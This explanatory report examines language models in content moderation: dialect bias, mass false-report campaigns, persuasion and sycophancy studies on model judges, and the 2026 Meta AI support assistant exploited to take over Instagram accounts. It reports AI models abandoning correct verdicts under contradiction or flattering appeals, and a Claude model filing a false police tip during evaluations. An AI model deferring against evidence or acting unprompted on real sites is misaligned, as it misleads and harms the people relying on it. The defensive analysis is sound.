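The simplest remedy is to have community members label the training and test data. This would make the reference labels more credible, but a small panel can't represent a whole community. All nine people who labelled Bazaid and Zubiaga's comments were between 20 and 31, for example, and older Egyptians might well disagree with them about sexism. Native speakers also disagree with test designers: French speakers called 55% of Sabadin's supposedly harmless French sentences hateful. The work is unpleasant too, and it would fall on the people the abuse targets.

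Telling the model which dialect a text is in takes less effort, but a label alone does little good. In *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) added the dialect's name to prompts for four small language models classifying Arabic text as safe or unsafe. Three models' macro-F1 scores did not change, and the fourth's fell from 0.74 to 0.70. A label may even do harm. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found that describing people as dialect speakers increased models' bias against them more than showing text in the dialect did.

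A better approach is to explain to the model how a group uses language. Dorn and colleagues told the models whether the author belonged to the group and added four worked examples. On posts by group members, Llama 2's precision rose from 19% to 40%, while its recall fell from 90% to 78%. GPT-3.5's precision rose from 18% to 31%, but it caught 53% of harmful posts by outsiders, down from 64%. Platforms seldom know whether an author is gay or transgender. Asking would create a sensitive database, and abusive users could lie.

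Retraining can produce larger gains. In Zaghouani's test, a small model trained on about a billion Arabic tweets and then on the test's own training examples scored 0.95, while the prompted language models scored at most 0.74. But a much simpler program that mainly counted words and letter combinations scored 0.93, so the task required little understanding. The test also used requests to chatbots, not reported posts.

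Even the best model scored only 0.85 on Moroccan Arabic, compared with 0.95 or more on the other varieties. Part of that gap may come from the test's choice of harmless examples. The Moroccan ones dealt with self-harm, violence and harassment, where harmless content is hard to tell from harmful. The Egyptian, Algerian and Palestinian ones all dealt with adult content. In Algerian and Palestinian, no adult example was unsafe, so a model could label the harmless examples correctly from their topic alone.

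*TWGuard* (2026) reports fewer false positives and a higher F1 after its developers adapted a guard model to Taiwan. PolyGuard's results in Arabic and Hindi show that including a language in training is not enough alone, and a platform would have to repeat the adaptation for each community as slang changed. Another option is to adjust a model's internal activity while it runs. According to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), this shifted models' preference for standard English more than prompting or a light form of retraining did. The study did not test moderation, and companies that rent a closed model can't use the method because they don't have access to the model's internals.

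A platform could instead set a separate threshold for each language or dialect. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that an older classifier gave African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of standard English, and argued that the greater harm comes from a seemingly neutral threshold that turns such scores into decisions. Scores also differ between languages. For a classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested, the typical score of a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 for both languages, the classifier wrongly flagged many more sentences in Portuguese.

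Separate thresholds can correct scores that are too high, but they can't help a model tell abuse from harmless speech. That classifier's AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.64 in every language, so raising the threshold for Portuguese would have spared harmless posts mainly by letting more hate through. Much of the abuse in a minority dialect is probably aimed at other speakers of it, so leniency towards the group's writers can leave victims in the same group less protected.

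The main objection to separate thresholds is that they treat users unequally. Suppose a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a violation in standard English but only 50% in a dialect, where an 80% chance requires a score of 0.95. If the platform sets its thresholds at 0.8 and 0.95, it will remove a standard English post that scores 0.9 but leave up a dialect post with the same score. With a single threshold of 0.8, however, the platform would punish dialect speakers on much weaker evidence, so separate thresholds are fairer if equal treatment means requiring equal evidence.

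The practical objections to dialect thresholds are harder to answer. A platform has to guess each writer's dialect, which can amount to guessing their race. It will sometimes guess wrong, many people mix dialects in one sentence, and abusers could imitate a dialect to get the more lenient rule. Separate thresholds for whole languages avoid most of these problems, because software can usually recognise a language without inferring anything sensitive about the writer.

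## Can false-report campaigns get innocent people punished?

They can, although platforms rarely confirm it in a particular case. In mass reporting, many accounts coordinate to report one target, often regardless of whether the target broke a rule. For example, Jonas might write a harmless post criticising a mayor, and 300 of the mayor's supporters might report it as hate speech.

Their reports could hurt Jonas in several ways. If the platform uses the number of reports to rank its review queue, someone will review his post sooner, and every review is a chance for an error. The platform may also act on the count before anyone has judged the post. On Reddit, for example, a community can set the AutoModerator program to hide any post that reaches a chosen number of reports. Reviewers may also treat the count as evidence, on the assumption that 300 people can't all be wrong.

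The supporters could instead spread their reports over many of Jonas's posts. According to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), Meta gives accounts strikes for violations and disables those that reach a threshold. When users report a whole account, Meta looks at its name, profile picture, strike history and a few recent posts. The number of reports is not on that list, but wrongful strikes from earlier reports would count against Jonas.

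*Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022) distinguishes false reports that are meant to harm a person from "poison reports", which are meant to make a platform worse at recognising true ones. One campaign can do both. If it files 300 false complaints about Jonas, for example, Mira's report of a real threat has to wait while reviewers work through them.

### What Meta has confirmed

Most of the documented cases involve Meta. In July 2021, it removed E47, a Vietnamese Facebook group that had mobilised its members to report posts they disliked, according to VOI's *Facebook Removes Network Of Accounts Used To Report Posts From Anti-government Activists*. That December, Meta announced that it had removed a separate Vietnamese network for mass reporting (Gleicher, 2021, *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report*). Its members had filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against critics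 of the government, mostly from real and duplicate accounts, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government*. They often renamed fake accounts after a target and then reported the target as the impostor.

The following spring, Meta (2022) said it had removed a network in Russia that repeatedly reported people in Ukraine and Russia for invented violations. These announcements confirm that the campaigns took place, but they do not include how many targets lost a post or an account.

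Other people file false reports for money. In 2021, Vice found services that offered to get Instagram accounts banned, along with free scripts that would report an account repeatedly. ProPublica investigated a man known as OBN, who boasted of making about $300,000 from "banning and unbanning pages". It found that he had prompted Meta to ban a number of influencers and entertainers. People who sell bans often target users whose posts come close to breaking the rules on nudity, which makes a false report more plausible.

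The best evidence that false reports can get accounts disabled comes from Meta's February 2025 lawsuit against Idriss Qibaa, who had claimed on a podcast that more than 200 people paid him every month to keep their accounts. According to 404 Media's *Meta Sues Alleged Violent Extortionist For Holding Instagram Accounts Hostage*, Meta alleged that Instagram disabled accounts on the same day that Qibaa submitted misleading reports about them, and reinstated some of them that day. This suggests that a brief check could have prevented those bans. Qibaa was later sentenced to three years in prison, but for extortion, money laundering, stalking and threats, according to *Las Vegas Man Sentenced To Three Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Nevada.

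The causes of the 2026 cases are less clear. Between 16 and 18 January, Instagram suspended more than 20 Serbian accounts belonging to news outlets, journalists and activists, then restored them after public complaints. *Instagram sabotage*, by the Serbian digital rights group SHARE Foundation, reports that several of the accounts had gained a surge of fake followers shortly before they were suspended. The foundation could not tell whether the fake accounts had also filed reports or whether the surge itself had triggered Meta's software. After another wave of attacks, it asked Meta to investigate.

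Within about 24 hours in early September, Instagram disabled dozens of accounts linked to anti-government protests in Albania, including the verified account of an opposition member of parliament. CEETV's *Wave of Instagram account closures and restrictions in Albania* (2026) describes a pattern of copyright complaints in the preceding weeks, some against videos the protesters said they had filmed themselves. Repro Uncensored's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution* says that some accounts received several copyright notices within minutes, and that one person who filed reports admitted to being paid $1,800 in cryptocurrency to take down multiple accounts.

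That admission reached the public through a campaign group, and nobody has established who paid. Babel reports that the government denied any involvement and that Meta reinstated some accounts it had blocked by mistake. But Meta did not say whether anyone had abused its reporting tools.

Wrongful suspensions can also happen without a campaign. Free Press' *Tell Meta* says that Meta blamed its automated systems when Instagram shut out No Kings, an American protest coalition, for several hours on 17 October 2026. *Hey Meta*, a petition from the LGBTQ rights group All Out, says that Instagram wrongly suspended hundreds of LGBTQ accounts, but it doesn't show that anyone had reported them.

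In these cases, Meta has publicly linked particular bans to false reports only in the Qibaa lawsuit, where it had an interest in making that claim. We can infer little from this about how often such campaigns succeed, because Meta holds the records and has little reason to publicize its mistakes.

Targets usually can't find out whether false reports led to their punishment. A moderator interviewed for *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025) said that their team's notices named the broken rule but not the offending message, and another said that users had to open a ticket to learn more. Some penalties come with no notice. In AlgorithmWatch's *The Insta-mafia*, an Instagram user found that her posts had stopped appearing in the "explore" tab after somebody reported her. Users in the EU get somewhat more information because the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their sanctions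 and, where relevant, disclose whether a report prompted them, but Serbia and Albania are outside the EU.

### Why 300 reports can mean nothing

Suppose 5% of posts like Jonas's break a rule, so the odds of a violation are 1 to 19. Suppose honest users are also four times as likely to report a violating post as a harmless one. Each honest report then multiplies the odds by four, provided the reporters judged the post independently. After three such reports, the odds are 64 to 19, a probability of 77%.

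If one person judged the post and two friends copied the report without reading the post, the three reports contain no more information than one, so the odds are 4 to 19, a probability of 17%. If all three would have reported Jonas whatever he wrote, the probability stays at 5%.

| Reports | Independent and honest | Copies of one honest report | Filed regardless of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 5% |
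| 3 | 77% | 17% | 5% |
| 5 | 98% | 17% | 5% |
| 300 | almost 100% | 17% | 5% |

In general, with base rate b and k independent honest judgements, the odds of a violation are 4^k × b / (1 − b). The platform can see the number of reports but has to estimate k. If it assumes the mayor's 300 supporters judged independently, it will treat their reports as near proof of a violation, even though they provide no evidence of one.

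Audience size also matters, because each person who saw the post and did not report it is evidence in Jonas's favour. Suppose 4% of viewers report a violating post and 1% report a harmless one. Three honest reports from an audience of ten raise the probability of a violation to 73%, but three from an audience of 100 raise it only to about 15%. Popular accounts attract more reports simply because more people see their posts, so a fixed threshold of, say, 20 reports disadvantages them most.

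### What changes when a language model decides

A language model can judge Jonas's post without knowing how many people reported it. If the platform leaves the count out of the prompt and decides each post once, 300 reports have the same effect on the verdict as one. This is an advantage over a system that acts on the number of reports. But it doesn't help Jonas if other software hides his post before the model reads it.

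The advantage also shrinks if the platform runs the model again for every report. Suppose the model rules against a harmless post in 1% of runs, and the runs are independent. After 300 reports, the chance of at least one wrongful verdict is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%.

At a temperature of zero, the same prompt nearly always produces the same verdict, so attackers gain little by repeating a report. But they can change the prompt by choosing a different reason from the reporting menu. Bluesky offers 39 reasons. If the model had an independent 1% chance of error under each, reporting a post under all of them would produce at least one wrongful verdict 32% of the time. In practice, the errors would be concentrated on borderline posts, since most verdicts hardly ever change. Repeated reporting is therefore most dangerous for people who post borderline content, the sort of people already targeted by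 those who are paid to get Instagram accounts banned.

Attackers can also report many posts once each. If the supporters reported 500 of Jonas's harmless posts and the model erred on 1% of them, he could receive five strikes. One of Meta's help pages lists five strikes as the threshold for a 30-day ban on posting, but another lists ten, a contradiction that the Oversight Board criticised. Meta limits the damage from reports of old posts by giving no strike, for most violations, if the post is more than 90 days old.

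A false report can do more harm when it concerns something the model cannot check. If an attacker copies Jonas's name and photo and then reports him for impersonation, the model may be unable to tell the two profiles apart without their creation dates and perhaps proof of identity. Copyright claims are even harder to check, because a protest video seldom shows who filmed it. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Silencing Journalists Online* describes impostor accounts and fake copyright complaints as tools for silencing journalists, and the same two methods appeared in Vietnam and Albania. A model that was better at reading posts would have done little to stop either method. Someone filing a false report could also invent a history of threats, though how much that would sway a model is a separate question.

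No published experiment seems to test whether a model's verdict on a post changes with the number of reports, or with whether the same reports are described as independent or coordinated. Researchers could easily test the effect of the number by taking several hundred posts with agreed labels, telling the model that 0, 1, 30 or 300 people had reported each one, and counting the changed verdicts. Without such evidence, platforms would do better to keep the report count out of the prompt.

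*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) studies language models that help users write reports of illegal content under EU law. Its template requires at least one argument for reporting the post and one against, with references to the relevant rules. That might make an honest but mistaken user reconsider, but a malicious user could delete the argument against reporting.

### Machine-written reports

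Language models can cheaply write thousands of complaints that all look different. At the prices Thomas and colleagues quoted in 2024, a model could write 10,000 complaints of 500 characters each for about $2.50, while human reviewers would charge $800 to assess them. A model could assess them for a similarly small sum, plus the cost of including the platform's policy in each prompt. Platforms may therefore find it hard to avoid automated adjudication where automated reporting is common.

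Attackers gain more from easily generated text when a form asks for an explanation, as copyright claims and legal notices do, than when users report a post by choosing a reason from a menu. With a menu, the main limit on attackers is how many accounts they control.

Software developers have already had this problem with reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of the year's security reports to the project were AI-generated junk. Only about 5% of all reports identified a real vulnerability. Each report took up three or four people, often for half an hour or more. If three people spent half an hour on each, finding one real flaw would take 30 hours of work. In January 2026, the project stopped paying rewards for reports.

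But banning machine-written reports would have been a mistake. Later in 2025, Stenberg credited researchers who used AI tools with finding dozens of real bugs in curl. Models have improved greatly since then, so whether a machine wrote a report is an increasingly poor guide to whether it is true.

An AI model can also file a false report without being told to lie. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, Fortune reported that October in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. It was one of several unintended actions that Anthropic's models took on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The tip was marked as spam, but the incident took two months to come to light, a delay the police called "unacceptable". A site that accepts tips from strangers can't rely on reporters' track records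 to catch this kind of error, so the police have to check the facts in the tip.

### Defences and their effect on honest victims

Merging duplicates is probably the best first step. The platform groups all reports about one post, decides the case once, and reopens it only if a later report cites a different rule or new evidence. Jonas then faces one decision instead of 300. But a wrong dismissal can also block later valid reports. If the model misses Jonas's real threat against Mira the first time, her friends' reports won't reopen the case unless they add something new, such as an earlier message from him.

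Rate limits, which cap the number of reports from each account, are easier to get round. One script that Vice found stopped after about 40 reports to stay under Instagram's limit, but somebody with 25 accounts could still file 1,000. The same limit would prevent a woman who receives 200 abusive messages in a night from reporting 160 of them. A platform could avoid this by letting her submit the messages together as one report.

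Software can also look for signs of coordination, such as identical wording or a burst of reports from new accounts. This will catch some networks, but campaigners can use language models to vary the wording, and the Vietnamese campaign used many real accounts. Honest people also coordinate. If someone posts a Jewish family's address with a call to attack them, members of their synagogue may all report it within minutes. A platform that finds evidence of coordination should therefore count the reports as one complaint, but not dismiss it.

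Unusual activity around an account should also never count against the target. In Serbia, two news outlets each gained about 23,000 followers within an hour on 22 January. If such activity is enough to get an account suspended, an attacker can buy fake followers for it without filing any reports.

Track records are more promising because they can distinguish honest reporters from people who report regardless of content. If a share u of someone's past reports proved valid and the base rate of violations is b, a new report from them multiplies the odds of a violation by [u / (1 − u)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)]. For someone who reports at random, u equals b and the multiplier is one. At a base rate of 5%, the honest user in the earlier example, whose reports multiply the odds by four, is right only 17% of the time.

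A platform that ignored everyone whose reports usually failed would therefore throw away useful information. It would also need a long record before it could judge anyone. A rule that distrusted people after three failed reports in a row would wrongly distrust 56% of honest users like the one above after their first three reports.

The platform usually measures a reporter's success by its own verdicts, which makes matters worse. In the tests by Sabadin and colleagues, one guard model missed 63% of hateful Arabic sentences. An Arabic speaker who reported only real hate speech to a platform using that model would have most reports rejected and soon look like a nuisance. Malicious users could build a good record by reporting obvious spam before falsely reporting Jonas. Keeping separate records for each rule and language, based on cases that people have checked, would be safer.

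Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act makes one such defence compulsory for all but the smallest platforms. A platform must warn people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" notices and, if they continue, stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. The same applies to unfounded complaints in its appeals system. Before suspending someone, the platform must consider how many unfounded notices they sent, what share of their total these made up, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what they intended.

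Article 23 is better suited to one persistent liar than to a crowd. If each of the mayor's 300 supporters files a single false notice, none of them has filed false notices frequently, as the article requires. The article covers notices of illegal content, so a report that only alleges a breach of the platform's own rules may fall outside it.

Its wording protects honest reporters fairly well. According to the law's preamble, a notice is manifestly unfounded only if a layperson could see that without any substantive analysis. That excludes most reports that a model narrowly rejects and most that depend on context. But a platform might simply treat every rejected notice as manifestly unfounded. Suppose Mira reports 200 messages from a stalker, and the model judges each one separately and rejects 120. Her many rejected reports would make her look like an abuser of the system, even though a rejected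 message such as "I like your new front door" may be the most frightening one, because it suggests the stalker has seen her home.

Victims already struggle to get platforms to act on their reports. In the case the Oversight Board reviewed, an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta acted on the posts only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and even then it needed two rounds of review. The Board noted that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. Platforms could reduce the risk of ignoring real victims by moving a distrusted reporter's complaints down the queue instead of discarding them, and by reviewing any report of a threat to life, whoever sends it.

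## Can the wording of a report, post or appeal sway the model?

Wording has swayed language models on other tasks. In tests using exam questions and mathematics, models have given up correct answers because somebody contradicted them, and have marked flawed work more generously because its author appealed for approval. It is uncertain how far the same wording would sway a verdict on a harm report.

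Suppose Mira adds a note to her report saying that Jonas has threatened her before, and Jonas writes in his appeal that they have cycled together for years. The platform's software puts the policy, the reported comment and either the note or the appeal into one prompt. Labels can show who wrote what, but everything reaches the model as text, and the model's training largely determines how much weight it gives each part. The model can't check either story unless the platform gives it records. People can also disguise content or include instructions aimed at the model.

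An unchecked claim can still be evidence. Suppose 40% of people with valid reports mention earlier threats, and only 5% of people with invalid reports do. A mention then multiplies the odds of a violation by eight. If 20% of all reports are valid, that raises the probability of a violation from 20% to 67%. But if people learn that mentioning threats helps a report succeed, and 40% of invalid reports start to include a mention too, it should leave the probability at 20%. A model that sees one report at a time can't detect this change.

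### Contradicting the model

Models often defer to the person they are talking to, a tendency called sycophancy. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured it with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, logic and common sense. Eight models answered the questions, and when two disagreed, the researchers challenged one with the other's answer. The challenged model had been right in about half of these cases, and the challenge was right in the rest.

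The table shows how often the models adopted the rival answer, averaged across all eight. In the last row, the model received both answers together and chose between them, with no user objecting.

| How the rival answer arrived | Adopted overall | Adopted when the first answer was right | Adopted when the first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat assertion ("The answer should be C") | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |
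| Full reasoning, with a request to assess it | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| Answer alone, with a request to assess it | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| Both answers side by side | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% |

In the first and fourth rows, the model gets the same information, a rival answer without any reasons, but the flat assertion succeeded more than three times as often. Some of this difference may be obedience, because "The answer should be C" sounds like a correction from the person the model works for, while the other prompt asked for an assessment. Jonas is a party to the case and has no authority over the model, so a platform can reduce this risk by presenting Jonas's appeal as a document to assess.

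Objections can lower overall accuracy when enough first decisions are right, even though every kind of challenge in this test corrected a larger share of wrong answers than it spoiled of right ones. Half the first answers in the test were wrong, and a platform's first decisions should be much better than that. If *a* is the share of first decisions that are right, and objections overturn a share *c* of the right ones and *w* of the wrong ones, accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*w* − *ac*. This change is negative once first decisions are more than about 55% accurate for flat assertions, or about 64% for the side-by-side comparison.

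If a model made 1,000 decisions with 90% accuracy and the losing party objected to each with a flat assertion, the model would correct 93 of the 100 wrong decisions but reverse 681 of the 900 right ones. Only 312 decisions would then be right. Real appeals would go much better, because the test used only questions that had divided the models, and most moderation cases are easier. GPT-4.1 gave up 47% of its right answers after a flat assertion, while Llama 3.3 70B gave up 98%. All eight models tested are now old, and current ones may give up fewer right answers.

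### Authority, loyalty and pity

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested appeals that, unlike contradiction, have nothing to do with the question the model is deciding. They had GPT-4o write solutions to mathematics problems with deliberate errors, added persuasive sentences to some copies, and asked 14 models to mark each copy from 0 to 5. Since the mathematics was identical, any difference in the mark came from the added words or from chance.

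The next table covers four of the models on six sets of problems, which makes 24 comparisons for each type of appeal.

| Appeal | Comparisons in which the mark rose | Average rise in those comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The marker has approved similar work before | 22 | 3.55% |
| The author's effort deserves a fair return | 23 | 2.34% |
| The marker's own values favour the solution | 20 | 2.33% |
| An expert has checked the solution | 18 | 2.49% |
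| The marker is perceptive | 16 | 1.21% |
| Most people agree with the solution | 11 | 1.41% |
| The author worked under hardship | 7 | 0.89% |

The averages leave out the comparisons in which an appeal failed or backfired, so they overstate the usual effect. Pleading hardship lowered the marks from one large model, Qwen 2.5 72B, on all six sets. A claim of majority support, the appeal most like pressure from many reports, helped in fewer than half the comparisons.

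Most of these effects are small. One of the largest raised GPT-3.5's average mark from 3.88 to 4.19. A shift like that would matter mainly for cases near a threshold. Suppose a platform removes comments that score above 80%, and a persuasive report raises the score by two percentage points. This affects only comments that would otherwise have scored between 78% and 80%, but if 2% of 10,000 reported comments fall in that band, the platform could remove 200 comments because of how the reports were worded.

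GPT-3.5 gave the flawed solutions around four marks out of five even without persuasive wording. Some of those marks were presumably fair credit for partly correct work, but the scores suggest that missed errors were a bigger problem than persuasion. A more capable model should miss fewer errors. Larger models were still swayed by persuasion, however, and Hwang and colleagues found that combining several appeals increased the effect.

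### Length and order

Length and order can also influence a verdict. Kim and Khashabi cite earlier studies in which models preferred longer answers to shorter ones of similar quality. In their own experiment, removing half the sentences from a rival argument lowered its success rate from 56.1% to 43.3%. This also removed some of the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length.

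Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored both arguments in 319 cases on a 25-point scale to test whether quality mattered. Successful challenges scored 0.9 points higher than the original argument on average, and unsuccessful ones scored 2.6 points lower. So the models did respond to quality, although Gemini may share their bias toward fluent prose.

Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the position of an answer can affect how a model rates it. Yagubyan's reruns probably showed the same effect. If a platform asks a model to weigh Mira's account against Jonas's, it can run the comparison in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a sign that the case is close. This doubles the number of model runs and doesn't correct a bias toward the longer account.

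The timing of an argument can also sway a model. Kim and Khashabi tested eight models, and all except GPT-4o mini were more likely to accept a full argument when a user presented it after the model had answered than when the model saw both answers together. This is a concern for appeals, which come after the decision.

### Who benefits from a persuadable model?

A persuadable model favours people who can argue. In Kim and Khashabi's test, a wrong answer with full reasoning won 45.2% of the time, while a right answer without reasoning won 31.7%. Wrong answers with full reasoning also did better in seven of the eight models individually. If appeals worked the same way, about 45 of every 100 people with bad cases who argued at length would win, compared with about 32 of every 100 people with good cases who merely stated them.

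A model can fairly give weight to an explanation that adds relevant information, as when Jonas explains that Mira's photo shows her new bike. Rewarding length or polish that adds nothing is unfair, because people who write in a second language, or who are too frightened or busy to write much, would lose cases that others would win. A speaker of a minority dialect could be disadvantaged twice, if the model misreads first the post and then the appeal.

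Anyone can now ask a model to write their appeal, which would help honest people who write badly. But if most people did this, winning would become a weaker sign of being right, and anyone who still wrote their own appeal would be at a greater disadvantage. In the experiment, full reasoning raised the success rate of right answers from 31.7% to 66.4%, and of wrong answers from 16.4% to 45.2%. A right answer was therefore 1.9 times as likely to win as a wrong one when neither had reasons, but only 1.5 times as likely when both did.

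Reports chosen from a menu leave less room for advocacy than appeals do. The first decision usually comes before Jonas has had a chance to speak, and Mira may have no say in his appeal. A deferential model would tend to favour Mira at first and Jonas on appeal. The two errors would partly cancel out for users who appeal, but those who don't know how to appeal, or have given up on appealing, would keep their wrongful penalties.

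### Are people harder to sway?

Hwang and colleagues suggest that human evaluators, unlike models, may have training in spotting irrelevant persuasion, but they tested no humans. People can be persuaded too. Fraudsters have long relied on talking staff into making exceptions, and the computer scientist Engin Kirda observes in Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* that scams that used to target people now also target AI agents. Personal contacts can also sway a company. The journalist in the Oversight Board case got Meta to act only through employees she knew. A model has an advantage here because it has no personal ties to the people who file reports.

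Length may also have the opposite effect on human reviewers. A contractor with a minute for each case will probably skim a long appeal, but a model processes all of it.

Wording that sways a model can keep working as people share and reuse it. A human reviewer who has read the same sentence 50 times will probably grow suspicious, but a model that judges each case separately has no memory of the earlier ones. Adding a human check helps less than it might seem to, because if the wording has swayed the model, the model's verdict and written reasons may repeat the writer's argument to the reviewer with the platform's apparent endorsement.

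### The Instagram takeovers

Attackers can exploit a model that has the power to act on what people tell it. In March 2026, Meta launched an AI support assistant for people who had lost access to their accounts or received mistaken penalties, and who had long struggled to reach anyone at the company. Attackers used the assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts. According to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, more than six weeks later.

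Meta told the state that the breach had affected 20,225 people. SecurityWeek reports that a Meta lawyer said the number could be lower, because some of the people who got into the accounts may have owned them. Later reports, including Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), gave a higher figure. The affected accounts included those of the cosmetics retailer Sephora and a senior US Space Force official, as well as the dormant Obama White House account. The attackers could read private messages as well as post.

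Press reports generally said that the attackers had tricked or persuaded the chatbot. But in a breach notice quoted in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), Meta said the tool had "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug elsewhere that kept the system from properly verifying who was asking. If that is right, the incident is weak evidence of how persuadable the model was, since an ordinary program with the same missing check could have made the same mistake.

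Either way, Meta should never have relied on the model's judgement as the safeguard. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". Likewise, a model that can permanently delete Jonas's account because Mira's harm report is convincing has too much power, even if reports like hers are usually true.

Meta told affected users to reset their passwords and verify their identity again. It also removed the code that let the assistant reset accounts, and began checking its other chatbots. *This Week in Security* reports that Meta temporarily disabled the chatbot, while *Android Authority* says Meta paused only the recovery tool and continued its wider expansion of AI.

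### Which defences help?

Telling the model to ignore persuasion is the easiest defence, but Hwang and colleagues found that such warnings only partly reduced the effect. Changing what the model reads, and in what order, is more promising.

A platform can have the model judge the reported item before it sees either party's claims. Their rhetoric then can't affect that verdict, and the platform can count how often the model changes it after reading the claims. But if the model reads Jonas's objection in the same conversation, it may be more likely to change its verdict, as most models were in Kim and Khashabi's test. They recommend starting a new session and asking the model to evaluate the competing answers there. That setting gave the best balance of corrections to new mistakes, though the models still abandoned 31% of their right answers.

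Some comments, such as "Bring a helmet", can't be understood without the parties' accounts. The model should therefore be able to answer "cannot tell" in its first verdict. Otherwise it has to guess, and the platform may then treat new information as an attempt to talk it out of a sound decision.

Separating evidence from argument would help reduce the advantage of fluent writers. One model could reduce each statement to its factual claims, such as "Jonas sent a threat on 3 May", and a second could decide the case from those claims. Mira's plain note and a lawyer's letter would then look much alike. However, the first model could still be swayed by the wording or drop something important. In a harassment case, Mira's fear may be part of the evidence, and leaving it out as rhetoric would be unfair to her.

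The platform can then check the claims against its own records, which is its greatest advantage over an outside judge. It can look up whether Jonas sent that message and whether Mira had blocked him. A 2025 case shows how much this can matter. Meta banned six accounts belonging to the head of JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States, over alleged child exploitation material. A New York Times report, summarised in Chinese in 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), says she sent identity documents and complained to regulators without success.

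She lives in Atlanta, and shortly before the ban Meta had warned her about suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore. After the newspaper asked about the case, Meta restored the account, concluding that hackers had taken it over. Meta's older moderation tools, not a language model, had imposed the ban. The login records were still far more useful evidence than anything she could have written in an appeal. But records won't show what Jonas said to Mira in the street, and a platform that treats unrecorded threats as false will fail many victims.

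Limits on what the model may do alone are the most dependable defence, because they don't require it to recognise manipulation. Social Media Today (2026) argues that people can phrase a request in so many ways that no company can block every misuse. That is a good reason to doubt filters that look for suspicious wording, but ordinary software outside the model can enforce a rule whatever the wording. It can refuse to restore an account until the owner has proved their identity, or let the model hide a comment for a day but require a person to approve a permanent ban.

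Meta built the assistant because locked-out users could not reach a person, and those users still need help when it loses the power to restore accounts. If nobody is available to make the decisions the model is not allowed to make, these limits will make it harder for rightful owners to recover their accounts as well as for attackers to steal them.

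## What do appeals reveal about first decisions?

If a platform wrongly punishes Jonas, or wrongly dismisses Mira's report, an appeal may be the only way to change the decision. Appeals also supply much of the public evidence on how well first decisions hold up on review. In the EU, platforms reverse about a third of the decisions that users appeal. That doesn't mean a third of all first decisions are wrong, and the figures rarely show whether a language model, an older tool or a person made the decision.

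### The right to appeal in Europe

Most of the figures on appeals exist because of the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 20 requires all but the smallest platforms to let users on either side of a report complain about a decision, free of charge, for at least six months. The platform must promptly reverse the decision if the complaint shows that it was unjustified.

Article 20 also requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, which the platform may not make "solely on the basis of automated means". This limit doesn't cover first decisions, so a model may dismiss Mira's report on its own but may not reject her complaint that way. It is less clear how much the staff must do. Someone who reads Jonas's appeal and checks the thread is plainly supervising, but it is doubtful whether approving 400 of a model's recommendations an hour, or one every nine seconds, should count.

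Platforms already have trouble with these duties. KPMG compared the independent audits the Act requires and reported that auditors gave more negative opinions on the content moderation rules than on any others, with Article 20 among the worst. The comparison doesn't show that automation was the reason.

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform pays most of the cost, and the body normally has 90 days to decide. Paddy Leerssen, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Tech Policy Press (2025) that this is easiest to understand as "an appeals right", although the platform does not have to follow the ruling.

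*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from User Rights, a certified dispute settlement body in Berlin where Eder and Russo work. Users who complained to it about TikTok got what they wanted 69% of the time, compared with less than 7% for Meta's platforms.

### The main figures

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal processes in the law's first two years, and that platforms reversed 30% of them.

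Very large platforms used a common EU template for the first time in their reports for the second half of 2025. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up these reports and finds that platforms fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million decisions (39.1%). That total includes online shops, which have little to do with harm reports and reverse a much larger share of decisions, such as 93.5% at the fashion retailer SHEIN. The total leaves out Google Search, which reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes.

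Outside bodies see about one case for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decide themselves. Appeals Centre Europe received enough material to review nearly 3,000 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, and it overturned 59% of them.

| Who decided the appeal | Type of first decision | Appeals decided | First decision reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All platforms, over two years | All types | 165 million | 30% |
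| TikTok, second half of 2025 | All types | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube, second half of 2025 | All types | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | Post removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | Post left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
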